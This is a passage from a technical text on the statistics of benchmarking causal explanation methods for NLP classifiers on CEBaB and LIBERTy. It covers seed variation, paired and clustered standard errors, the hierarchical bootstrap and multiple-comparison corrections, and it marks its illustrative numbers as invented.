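Matching methods also depend on which texts are available as matches. Gat and colleagues randomly split CEBaB's exclusive training set into two halves, using one to train their encoder and concept classifiers and the other to supply the matches. A new split would change both the training data and the available matches.

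### A new fine-tuning seed gives a different explained model

In the lobster example, making the food bad changed the classifier's five probabilities by (0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.30, −0.20). Suppose somebody fine-tunes the same BERT on the same reviews with a new seed. The new classifier might give the original review (0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.40) and the rewritten one (0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), so the effect is now

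(0.15, 0.35, 0.10, −0.25, −0.35).

Even if the two classifiers are equally accurate, an explanation that is exactly right for the old one has an L2 error of 0.23 on the new one. The benchmark therefore has to run every new classifier on both texts of each test pair and subtract one output from the other. Abraham and colleagues did this for each of their five seeds.

Reusing the old reference effects would do more than add noise. Suppose the effect for a given text pair is μ + d, where μ is the average over all seeds and d is a random deviation with an expected squared length of D. One method returns the exact effect for the new classifier. Another ignores the classifier and always returns μ. Their expected squared L2 errors are

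| | Exact method | Method that returns μ |
|---|---|---|
| References recomputed for the new classifier | 0 | D |
| References left over from the old classifier | 2D | D |

If the references still come from the classifier trained with the old seed, an exact explanation method scores worse than one that doesn't use the model at all. The exact method's error is 2D because the comparison includes the deviations of both the old and new classifiers.

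LIBERTy's counterfactual texts stay the same for every model, but a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned with another seed would need new reference effects computed on those texts.

### Stable averages, less stable individual effects

Abraham and colleagues published the average effect of each concept change on BERT, with the standard deviation over five seeds in brackets. They measured the effects in stars, based on the most probable rating.

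| Concept change | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From negative to positive | 1.90 (0.03) | 1.42 (0.04) | 1.27 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.02) |
| From negative to unknown | 1.00 (0.02) | 0.89 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.44 (0.00) |
| From positive to unknown | −0.82 (0.01) | −0.45 (0.01) | −0.50 (0.03) | −0.23 (0.02) |

No standard deviation exceeds 0.04 stars, so the seed hardly affects the answers to questions about BERT's average behaviour on these reviews, such as whether food matters more than service.

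The effects on individual reviews can vary much more. Suppose each effect has a random deviation that all pairs share, with variance A, and another that is independent for each pair, with variance B. Across seeds, the variances are

one individual effect: A + B

the average over n pairs: A + B/n.

Averaging over edit pairs removes most of the seed variation that is independent between pairs. CEBaB contains 898 edit pairs that change food between negative and positive, and the test set, with about 11% of the texts, should have roughly 100 of them. If the average effect of 1.90 comes from 100 independent pairs, its standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds is compatible with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 for each individual effect. An effect would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if, for example, it had a 10% chance of being one star away from its usual value. Any two of the classifiers would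 then disagree on about 18% of the effects, while their averages stayed within a few hundredths of a star.

The published table cannot show how much the individual effects differ between seeds. Reducing the output to the most probable rating also distorts the comparison, because a shift in probability from 0.41 to 0.39 can change the rating by a whole star, while a much larger shift elsewhere may leave it unchanged. To measure the instability directly, one could compute the L2 distance between two seeds' reference vectors for each text pair, then average over all pairs. This needs no new model runs. The average would also be the error from applying a perfect explanation of one classifier to the other.

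### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

A developer who wants to know how well a method explains one deployed classifier only needs to rerun the explanation method with different seeds, keeping the classifier fixed. A researcher who recommends the method to others wants to know how well it explains models trained in the same way, which requires fine-tuning with several seeds.

The simplest design fine-tunes several models and runs the explanation method once on each. The resulting spread applies to models trained in this way, but it mixes variation between models with the method's randomness. A nested design separates the two by running the method several times on each model, with a new seed each time. The spread within a model then shows a developer how much the method's results vary on a fixed model. The spread between models, after accounting for the method's noise, shows how much variation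 comes from fine-tuning.

A crossed design combines every explanation run with every model. This makes most sense when a run's output can be used with any model. For example, the same set of counterfactuals written by ChatGPT can go through all the classifiers. But INLP trains on one classifier's internal representations, so runs on different models that share a seed have little else in common.

To illustrate the differences in precision with invented numbers, suppose a method's error has a standard deviation of 0.02 between explained models and 0.03 between explanation runs. Assume also that, in the crossed design, an unusually good run is equally good on every model. The table gives the standard error of the average score, which is its typical distance from the value that unlimited repetition would give.

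| Design | Standard error for one particular model | Standard error for models trained this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 20 runs | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| 5 models, 1 run each | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| 5 models, 4 separate runs each (nested) | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 5 models, the same 4 runs on each (crossed) | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 20 models, 1 run each | 0.030 | 0.008 |

Twenty explanation runs on one model describe that model well but are a poor basis for predicting scores on another. If the only aim is an average over models trained this way, each explanation run should have its own model, provided that fine-tuning takes little compute. The crossed design produces twenty scores but is less precise than the nested one because it contains only four independent explanation runs.

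Gat and colleagues tested a method called causal matching on CEBaB. It trains an encoder to place a review close to counterfactuals that ChatGPT wrote for it, and far from texts in which the wrong concept changed. The training never uses the explained model, so the same encoder can be used for any number of models. Causal matching had the lowest average error of the matching methods on all five explained models, but an encoder that turned out well because of its random seed would also do well on all five. Good results on five explained models are therefore weaker evidence for the method than good results from five independently trained encoders would be.

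None of these designs covers everything that could vary. All five of Abraham and colleagues' BERT classifiers start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same set of reviews, so the spread across them doesn't include variation from a new pretraining run or a new sample of reviews.

### What the spread on CEBaB contains

Abraham and colleagues do not state whether they varied the explanation methods' seeds separately from the classifiers' seeds. Their standard deviations probably include variation from both, but comparing methods helps to separate the two sources.

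CONEXP only compares averages, so it has no random step of its own. For BERT with five classes, its L2 distance and norm difference both have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. This variation must come from the classifiers. TCAV's norm difference, which is roughly the average length of the reference effects, also has a standard deviation of 0.02. This suggests the average length changed by about that much from seed to seed.

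On norm difference, six of the seven methods have the same standard deviation, 0.02, and Approx has 0.01. Much of the spread may therefore come from changes in the target, which all methods share. If so, their scores would tend to rise and fall together, and the gap between two methods could vary less than either score.

With two classes, the spread differs much more between methods. INLP has an L2 distance of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ConceptSHAP has 0.76 with 0.06, while no other method has a standard deviation above 0.01. All the methods explained the same classifiers, so the extra variation has to do with INLP and ConceptSHAP themselves. Either their own training is unstable, or they are very sensitive to differences between the classifiers' internal representations. Running both methods several times on each classifier would show which is the case.

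Cosine distance also varies more across seeds than L2 distance when there are two classes. CONEXP's standard deviation is 0.05 on cosine distance but rounds to zero on L2. With two classes, a cosine change of 0.05 means that 2.5% of the pairs switched between the right and the wrong sign. If the effects in those pairs are close to zero, fine-tuning with a different seed can reverse their sign while barely changing the probabilities.

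### Randomness in concept directions

TCAV's direction for a concept is called a concept activation vector. The original method finds it by comparing examples of the concept with randomly chosen examples, so a new random sample gives a different direction. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed this variation mathematically and found that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They tested this result on datasets from four modalities.

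Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many random examples. The same rate should apply to the version of TCAV that Abraham and colleagues use in CEBaB if the model and text stay fixed, because small estimates are almost proportional to the vector. But that version compares texts that express a concept with texts labelled unknown, so it has no separate sample of random examples to enlarge. Its remaining randomness comes from the training procedure for the linear classifier.

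The effect of the seed also depends on the type of linear classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested this on two groups of points drawn at random in a plane, centred on (0, 1) and (5, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The correct concept direction is horizontal, because the centres differ only in their first coordinate. A hard-margin support vector machine, which draws the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, gave a direction that changed noticeably with the seed. A "pattern" vector, which follows how the points change between the groups, kept pointing in the correct direction.

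The boundary with the widest gap depends on the few points closest to it, which change with every sample, whereas a pattern vector uses all the points. With 100 points in each group, the line joining the two group averages would typically be less than two degrees from horizontal. A plane is far simpler than the hundreds of dimensions inside BERT, so the test shows a cause of instability but not how large the instability is in practice.

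A method's score can be stable across seeds even when the direction it finds is not. For BERT with five classes, TCAV's cosine distance was 1.00, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Random directions would give almost the same result for every seed, because errors in all directions average out over many pairs. Checking whether the explanation is stable requires comparing the estimates for the same text across runs, as well as the scores.

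Reporting only the best run hides how much results vary between random seeds. *A Geometric View* (2026) gives an example with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's internal state using many units, only a few of which are active at a time.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports its main synthetic-data results from the best seed for each configuration, because its constructive proofs show how to build a good solution. Across ten seeds per configuration, the choice of seed could substantially change how well the units captured a concept, but the overall trends stayed the same.

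The best score across seeds shows what a method can achieve, but a user who trains it once should expect the average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. Users also can't pick the run with the lowest ICaCE-Error, because they have no reference counterfactuals to calculate it with.

### Averaging over several matches or generated texts

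Some randomness can be reduced within a single explanation. Instead of one substitute for the counterfactual, a method can use K of them and average the estimated effects:

estimate = (1/K) Σ [ f(x̃_i) − f(x) ].

Gat and colleagues call averaging over K substitute texts Top-K. For matching, the substitutes are the K best matches, and for generation, they are K samples from the language model. If the substitutes' errors are independent and average zero, averaging over K substitutes divides the error variance by K.

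The table gives the mean of the three distances on CEBaB, averaged over five explained models.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Causal matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with a few examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Every method improved on average, but a few norm differences got slightly worse. For causal matching on BERT, the norm difference rose from 0.39 to 0.41, probably because averaging shortens the estimates.

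Generation with ChatGPT improved the least. Its L2 distance with a few examples fell from 0.40 to 0.36. If we treat these averages as root mean squares, only about 18% of the squared error with a single text came from sampling. The rest was common to all ten texts, as would happen if ChatGPT made the same unrequested change every time. On this estimate, even an unlimited number of samples would leave the L2 distance at about 0.36.

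Random matching gained the most from using ten matches instead of one, although ten random reviews carry no more information about the diner's experience than one does. Part of the gain in direction arises because the estimate and the reference effect share a starting point. In the simple case where all outputs are independent draws from one distribution, using ten matches lowers the cosine distance from roughly 0.5 to 0.33. Gat and colleagues measured a fall from 0.60 to 0.49. Ten random matches also have a lower combined error than a single match from Approx, so a fair comparison must use the same number of matches, K, for both methods.

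Averaging over matches does not always reduce the mean L2 distance. Suppose a two-class classifier is always certain, and 20% of the possible matches fall in the wrong class. A single match has an error of √2 in 20% of cases and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.28. Averaging very many matches gives an error of 0.28 every time. The mean squared error falls, but the mean L2 distance stays the same.

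Adding matches can also increase the error, because later matches resemble the original review less and their errors no longer average zero. When Gat and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the L2 error of causal matching fell until about K = 20 matches and then rose, and by K = 100 it was back to its level with a single match. They chose K = 10 arbitrarily. Extra matches take almost no extra time, since the encoder ranks all the candidates anyway. In their 2023 tests, generating ten texts with ChatGPT instead of one raised the time per explanation from about 2.5 to 3 seconds.

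The same averaging can make a reference effect more precise. Toker and colleagues mention it as an alternative to generating LIBERTy's texts at temperature zero. A benchmark could sample K independent counterfactuals for each concept change and average the model's outputs on them. This would divide the variance of the reference's sampling noise by K, but require K times as many texts.

### Models without a training seed

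Two of the models explained in LIBERTy, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, answer from a prompt without any training on the task. Evaluators cannot retrain GPT-4o with a new seed, so they have no practical way to measure how results would vary across models trained the same way. The remaining sources of variation are the prompt, how the model generates its answer, and the choice of test texts.

A new prompt, like a new fine-tuning seed, requires new reference effects and a new explanation run, because the explanation describes the model and the prompt together. If one prompt asks for the quality of a CV and another asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview, the model may respond differently to the applicant's age. Unlike seeds, prompts are not random draws from a known distribution, so the spread over five handwritten prompts describes only those five and depends on how much they were made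 to differ.

How the answer is read also matters. To explain two Llama-2 models, Gat and colleagues gave each review to the model with a request for a rating and recorded the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 as the next token. This gives the whole distribution without sampling. If a provider returns only a sampled answer, one has to ask repeatedly and count the ratings. With n independent answers per text, the expected squared error of the reference effect is

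[ (1 − Σ p_j²) + (1 − Σ q_j²) ] / n,

where p and q are the model's true probabilities for the original and the counterfactual. For the first lobster classifier's probabilities, the numerator is 1.46. Fifty answers per text would give a typical error of 0.17, about a third of the effect's length of 0.505, and reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 600 answers per text.

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling but leaves only the most probable rating, so an edit that lowers the probability of four stars from 0.90 to 0.50 may appear to have no effect. Sending the same text several times is a useful check that the answers are identical. Recording the exact model version also helps, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

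LIBERTy's main results give one average per method, dataset or model, without a measure of spread. They therefore don't show how much the scores for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 depend on the prompt and the test texts. For DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which Toker and colleagues fine-tuned, the effect of the fine-tuning seed is also unknown. Fine-tuned matching has an error of 0.16 on DeBERTa, compared with 0.34 for concept-vector matching, the next best method. A new seed seems unlikely to reverse a gap of that size, but the 0.01 gap between concept-vector matching and Approx in the overall averages could easily depend on the seed.

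## Reporting spread and testing whether two methods differ

CEBaB's results table gives S-Learner an L2 error of 0.74 (0.02) for BERT with five-class star ratings. The number in brackets is the standard deviation across five seeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends putting the standard error there instead. With five seeds, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so a table has to state which of the two it contains.

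### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose S seeds give the error scores e_1 to e_S, with mean ē. Then

standard deviation: s = √( Σ (e_i − ē)² / (S − 1) )

standard error: SE = s / √S

95% confidence interval: ē ± t × SE.

The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically lands from the average, which matters to somebody who will train only once. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of it but does not make it smaller. The standard error describes how far the average of S runs typically lands from the average of unlimited runs, and it shrinks as S grows. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. If somebody repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of these ranges would contain the average of unlimited runs.

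The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s. It is 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three. Dividing t by √S gives an interval of the mean plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations for five seeds and 2.48 for three. S-Learner's interval therefore runs from about 0.715 to 0.765. With the same standard deviation from three seeds, it would run from 0.69 to 0.79.

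A single new run can land well outside that interval. The range for one more seed is ē ± t × s × √(1 + 1/S), which for five seeds is about three standard deviations on either side of the mean. For S-Learner, this gives 0.68 to 0.80.

Wu and colleagues used three seeds to test causal proxy models, which learn to imitate the explained model on both original and counterfactual texts. When the explained model was GPT-2, one version had an L2 error of 0.41 (0.04), compared with 0.43 (0.01) for counterfactuals written by GPT-3. The interval for the proxy model runs from 0.31 to 0.51, so three seeds provide almost no evidence about which is better.

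These intervals assume that s is calculated with S − 1 in the denominator. Some software, including NumPy by default, divides by S, which makes the standard deviation 11% too small with five seeds and 18% too small with three. Papers rarely state which denominator they use.

### Two comparisons from CEBaB

For two methods with independent scores, the variances of the two averages add up:

SE of the difference = √( (s_A² + s_B²) / S ).

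On L2 distance, S-Learner scored 0.74 (0.02) and Approx 0.81 (0.01). The difference is 0.07, with a standard error of √(0.0005/5) = 0.01. A t interval that allows for unequal variances runs from about 0.045 to 0.095, so S-Learner clearly does better for BERT classifiers trained this way, at least on this test set.

On cosine distance, INLP scored 0.59 (0.03) and Approx 0.61 (0.01). The difference is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.014 and an interval from about −0.02 to 0.06. These scores are compatible with no difference, but also with INLP being better by 0.05, so they do not show that the methods are equally good.

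Rounding to two decimal places adds some uncertainty. A printed 0.74 could be anything from 0.735 to 0.745, so the L2 difference lies between 0.06 and 0.08 and the cosine difference between 0.01 and 0.03. Rounding matters more for the standard deviations, since the 0.01 for Approx could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 and a printed 0.00 could be as large as 0.005. Neither conclusion changes within these limits, although the cosine comparison comes close to significance in the most favourable case. Reporting a third decimal place would remove the problem.

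### Comparing methods seed by seed

The formula above treats the two sets of scores as independent, but Abraham and colleagues ran all their methods on the same explained models. The methods' scores can therefore rise and fall together, and subtracting one method's score from the other's for each model removes this shared variation. The invented scores below show how much difference the subtraction can make.

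| Explained model | Method A | Method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Seed 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Seed 3 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Seed 4 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Seed 5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Mean (standard deviation) | 0.73 (0.031) | 0.75 (0.027) | 0.02 (0.007) |

An unpaired test gives the difference a standard error of 0.018, nearly as large as the difference. The paired test uses the last column, which gives a standard error of 0.007/√5 = 0.003 and an interval from 0.011 to 0.029. Method A is better on all five models, which cannot be seen from the two means and standard deviations alone.

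The missing quantity is the correlation r between the two methods' scores:

variance of the differences = s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B.

CEBaB's table does not report the correlation r, so a reader can only calculate intervals for its extreme values. For S-Learner and Approx on L2, even a correlation of −1 would give 0.07 ± 0.037, which excludes zero, so the conclusion holds for any correlation. For INLP and Approx on cosine distance, a correlation of +1 would give 0.02 ± 0.025, which still includes zero. But if the unrounded difference is 0.03 and the unrounded standard deviations are closer to each other, a paired test could find a clear advantage for INLP, so settling this comparison requires the per-seed scores.

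Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, strongly recommend pairing and suggest using the same seed for both methods wherever possible. (Their appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two standard deviations, which is too large because the variances add instead.) For explanation methods, sharing the explained model matters most. A shared seed inside INLP and S-Learner would achieve little, since they use their random numbers for different things.

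### Variation from the test set

Every seed uses the same test reviews, so a paired test over seeds shows only whether two methods differ on those reviews. When estimating how a method performs on restaurant reviews in general, the choice of reviews is a second source of error. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population, and test reviews can be treated the same way.

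In CEBaB, the natural unit is a group, meaning an original review together with all its edits. The error for seed i and group g can be split into four parts:

error = overall mean + seed effect + group effect + interaction.

The seed effect is positive if a particular classifier is hard to explain on most reviews. The group effect is positive if a review is hard for most classifiers. The interaction covers what is left, such as a review that is hard for only one of the classifiers. With S seeds and G groups, the variance of the mean score is roughly

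seed variance / S + group variance / G + interaction variance / (S × G).

Adding seeds shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. A standard error calculated from published scores also omits the second term, because every seed used the same test set.

CEBaB's test set probably has about 270 groups. Of the 2,299 originals, 1,755 are in the training set, which leaves 544 for the development and test sets together. The table uses the estimate of 270 groups, with invented standard deviations of 0.02 for seeds, 0.30 for groups and 0.20 for the interaction.

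| Seeds | Test groups | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 270 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 270 | 0.019 |
| Unlimited | 270 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1,080 | 0.013 |

With five seeds and 270 groups, the standard error calculated from the published spread over seeds would be 0.010, half the true value. Using twenty seeds instead of five would reduce the true standard error by only a tenth.

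Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness affect results on five ordinary prediction tasks, including two with BERT. For each source, they trained each model 200 times while holding the other sources fixed. Resampling the training and test data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Explanation errors could behave differently, but nobody seems to have published the corresponding figures for CEBaB or LIBERTy.

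The three-term formula also applies to the difference between two methods, and here pairing helps again. If two methods find the same reviews difficult, much of the group effect cancels. When both have the same variance across groups, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but his own formula gives one half.)

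If the difference between S-Learner and Approx had a standard deviation of 0.30 across groups, the full standard error would be about 0.021 instead of 0.01. The L2 gap of 0.07 would still be more than three standard errors, but the gap of 0.01 between Approx and CONEXP would be less than half a standard error.

### Why whole groups have to stay together

CEBaB has 9,768 edit pairs from 2,299 originals, or about four per original. Treating all the pairs as independent overstates the amount of evidence, because several pairs can share the same original. For example, the original lobster review can be paired with an edit that makes the lobster terrible and with another that makes the waiter friendly. An odd prediction for the original then changes both reference effects.

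A clustered standard error allows for this. For n pairs with errors e and mean ē, it is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (e − ē) )² ).

Summing the deviations within each group before squaring gives a larger variance estimate when errors in the same group are positively correlated. If every group has m pairs and any two errors in a group have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the naive variance, which treats the errors as independent. With about four pairs per group and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 1.4 times the naive one.

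Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times the naive one for DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage. It was nearly twice the naive one for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 10% larger for RACE-H, another reading test.

The problem persists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing from the same year, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct values would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses several paraphrases of each question, and it resamples whole questions for the same reason that CEBaB groups must be resampled whole.

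Crowdworkers create a second kind of grouping, because one person could edit many originals, in both the training and test sets. Abraham and colleagues checked whether a RoBERTa classifier could recognise who had written a text. With ten workers to choose from, it was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that workers' writing styles matter little, although workers with similar styles can still make different unrequested changes.

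### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data that the researcher already has. A hierarchical bootstrap does this at more than one level, here for seeds and for groups of test texts. To compare methods A and B:

1. Save both methods' errors for every seed and every test pair, along with the original review that each pair came from.
2. Draw S seeds at random from the S available ones, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
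3. Draw G groups with replacement in the same way. Keep all the pairs in each group, and use the same groups for every seed from step 2.
4. Calculate the scores of both methods on this new sample, with the benchmark's usual weights for the concept changes, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Sort the differences. The values at 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list are the ends of the 95% interval.

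Step 3 uses the same groups for every seed, which is easy to get wrong. Drawing new groups for each seed would imply that each classifier had its own test set, and the group term would then shrink as the number of seeds grew, when it should stay the same.

The bootstrap works well for hundreds of groups but poorly for five seeds. If all the variation came from seeds, the bootstrap interval would extend about 0.8 standard deviations either side of the mean, whereas the t interval extends 1.24. For three seeds, the figures are 0.9 and 2.48. A safer calculation with few seeds is to average the paired differences over the seeds, bootstrap only the groups, and add the result to the seed variance:

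SE² = s_d² / S + (grouped bootstrap SE)²,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the per-seed differences. Multiplying this standard error by the t value for S seeds gives a cautious interval. The calculation counts the interaction term twice, which makes little difference when there are many groups.

For GPT-4o on LIBERTy, there is no training seed to resample, so step 2 does not apply. Bouthillier and colleagues note that for a model outside the researcher's control, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. This is true only if the model's answers are deterministic.

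Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce the noise in the answers. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a variance between questions of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance rises to 1/4. The score may look more stable across repeated runs, but it becomes a less precise estimate of performance on new questions.

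### The best seed and the best of many scores

Reporting only the best seed favors methods whose scores vary more across seeds. If errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. On cosine distance, INLP's best seed would score about 0.555 and Approx's about 0.598, so the gap of 0.02 between their means would grow to 0.043. Reporting the best seed also favors methods that were run more often. With twenty seeds, the expected advantage rises to 1.87 standard deviations, so a method can seem better than an identical one because its developers ran it with more seeds.

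In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) considers it safe to choose a seed by its validation score, because the choice then doesn't use the test set. Choosing a seed this way for an explanation method requires validation counterfactuals, such as those in CEBaB's development set.

Marking the best method in every row of a results table can also mislead, because each row would have a winner even if all the methods were equally good. The full results of Abraham and colleagues have 36 rows, one for each combination of four explained models, three distances and three numbers of classes. With eight columns for the seven methods and the random baseline, that makes 288 cells, and every row has at least one "best" method.

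When RoBERTa predicts three classes, for instance, TCAV and INLP have the lowest L2 error at 0.55 (0.01), followed by Approx at 0.56 (0.00). This difference is not significant in an unpaired test. TCAV's cosine distance of 0.99 and norm difference of 0.54 again suggest that its estimates are close to zero, so marking the lowest error as the best score would credit TCAV for predicting almost no effect.

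Testing every pair of the seven methods takes 21 tests per row, or 756 over the 36 rows. If no methods differed, an average of about 38 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Because the rows share reviews and classifiers, these false positives would tend to occur together and could look like a consistent pattern.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Within one row of 21 pairs, a p-value must therefore be below 0.0024. The L2 difference between S-Learner and Approx has a p-value of about 0.0005 in an unpaired test, so it passes, but it would fail a correction for all 756 pairs, which requires a p-value below 0.00007. Holm's method offers the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first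 failure.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, combines pairing and correction in one statistical model. He compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects and concluded that claims about their ranking need both. For explanation methods, the equivalent analysis would estimate an average error for each method and treat the explained models and the test groups as random samples.

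Corrections become very strict as the number of tests grows, so it helps to run fewer tests. A researcher can state in advance that the main result will be, for example, the L2 difference from Approx for BERT with five classes. That one comparison needs no correction, and the other results can be treated as exploratory. The researcher has to choose before seeing the results because a different method can win on each distance, as happens for BERT with five classes.

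Bouthillier and colleagues suggest highlighting every method that the test cannot separate from the best one. Wu and colleagues use a much narrower rule and bold ties only when the rounded averages are equal. Their main comparison avoids one form of selection bias by setting their causal proxy models against the lowest error that any earlier method achieved for each explained model and distance. Picking the lowest of several noisy averages favors the older methods, which makes the proxy models' lead more convincing.

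### How many seeds are enough

Bethard objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed. He reviewed 85 papers on language processing and classified 48 as using seeds in a risky way. Half of those fixed a single seed, and the other half varied only the seed to compare performance. In his view, the seed is a setting like the learning rate. Researchers who want to compare the best possible models should tune it, then resample the test set to measure the uncertainty. Researchers who want to compare whole types of model should vary all the settings, because different seeds at one learning rate cover only a small, unrepresentative part of the possibilities.

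Bouthillier and colleagues agree that varying the seed alone is too little, but they treat it as a source of noise to average over. Their formula for the variance of an average of k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V,

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs that share some choices, such as the settings from a single tuning search. With many runs, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρV. In the task where new initial weights helped most, even a large number of such runs was worth only about two runs with everything varied, including the tuning.

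For benchmarks of explanations, averaging over the explained model's seeds seems better than tuning the seed. Tuning it for a low ICaCE-Error would select the classifier that is easiest to explain, but a user needs an explanation of the classifier they already have. Bethard's other point does apply, because Abraham and colleagues did not tune their classifiers and trained them all with an initial learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 texts. Their five seeds therefore show the variation under only one training setup, and a different learning rate could change the reference effects more than a new seed does.

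The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the gap between the two methods. Bouthillier and colleagues propose calling one method meaningfully better if it wins in at least 75% of paired runs. They calculate that a study needs 29 runs to detect this with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a miss. If the published cosine scores for INLP and Approx were exact and independent, INLP would win about 74% of the time, so this comparison would need slightly more than 29 runs. On L2, S-Learner would beat Approx in more than 99% of runs, so five seeds are plenty.

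Pairing results by seed can greatly reduce the number of seeds needed. With the published standard deviations, an unpaired test would need about 22 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true cosine gap of 0.02. A paired test would need five if the per-seed differences had a standard deviation of 0.01.

The compute needed also varies by method. Fine-tuning BERT on 1,755 short reviews takes little enough to repeat with 20 or 30 seeds, and S-Learner adds only a small regression to each run. CausaLM has to retrain a language model for every concept. Varying every source of randomness, including the search for good settings, takes even more compute. In one comparison by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search. They recommend using a single search and varying every other source of randomness.

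Five paired seeds are a reasonable start, but three leave very wide intervals. If the methods are close, researchers can use the results from those five to estimate how many more seeds the study needs. They should fix that number before running them, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. Once the seed term is much smaller than the group term, money is better spent on new test texts than on more seeds. Adding texts is easier with LIBERTy, where a language model writes them, than with CEBaB, where people have to edit and label them.

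### What to put in a results table

A good row gives enough detail for a reader to repeat the comparison. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Item | Entry for method A |
|---|---|
| Mean L2 error | 0.74 |
| Spread over seeds | 0.023 (standard deviation, with S − 1 in the denominator) |
| 95% interval | 0.70 to 0.78, including variation from seeds and test groups |
| Seeds | 5 fine-tuning seeds for the explained model, with one new run of the method on each |
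| Test data | 1,150 pairs in 270 groups |
| Difference from Approx | −0.070, with a paired 95% interval of −0.110 to −0.030 |
| Per-seed scores released | Yes, with the error for each test pair |

Each row of a table should give its number of seeds, because the rows can come from different sources. Wu and colleagues' caption gives three seeds for the whole table, but the scores for the best earlier methods and for S-Learner without counterfactual training match the five-seed results of Abraham and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations. These scores probably come from the earlier paper, in which case the correct interval is half as wide as one calculated for three seeds.

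The released file needs one line for each combination of seed, method and test pair, identifying the original review and the concept change. With 5 seeds, 7 methods and 1,150 pairs, that is about 40,000 lines, small enough for a spreadsheet. Readers can then run paired tests and keep related pairs together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has routines for paired and clustered comparisons of language-model evaluations, using statistical methods that are decades old.

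## Comparing methods fairly across model families

Abraham and colleagues also ran their seven methods on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once. GPT-2 is a decoder, which processes text from left to right, and the LSTM is a recurrent network. A method can get a lower error on one model just because that model reacts less to the edits. With five star ratings, S-Learner has an L2 error of 0.60 on GPT-2 and 0.74 on BERT, but random guessing also has a lower error on GPT-2 (0.81) than on BERT (0.94). The guesses come from the same distribution for every classifier, so the difference must come from the reference effects, which are probably smaller for GPT-2.

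Cosine distance does not account for size, and S-Learner's scores on it are much closer together, at 0.63 for BERT, 0.64 for RoBERTa and the LSTM, and 0.59 for GPT-2.

### Dividing by a baseline's error

One remedy is to compare each error with the error of a trivial estimate on the same model:

normalised score = 1 − (method's error / baseline's error).

A perfect method scores 1, a method that only equals the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table shows this score for S-Learner's L2 error against two baselines, random guessing and always reporting no effect. Abraham and colleagues did not publish errors for the second baseline, so they are estimated here from the errors of methods whose outputs seem to have been close to zero (CausaLM for the LSTM, TCAV for the other three models).

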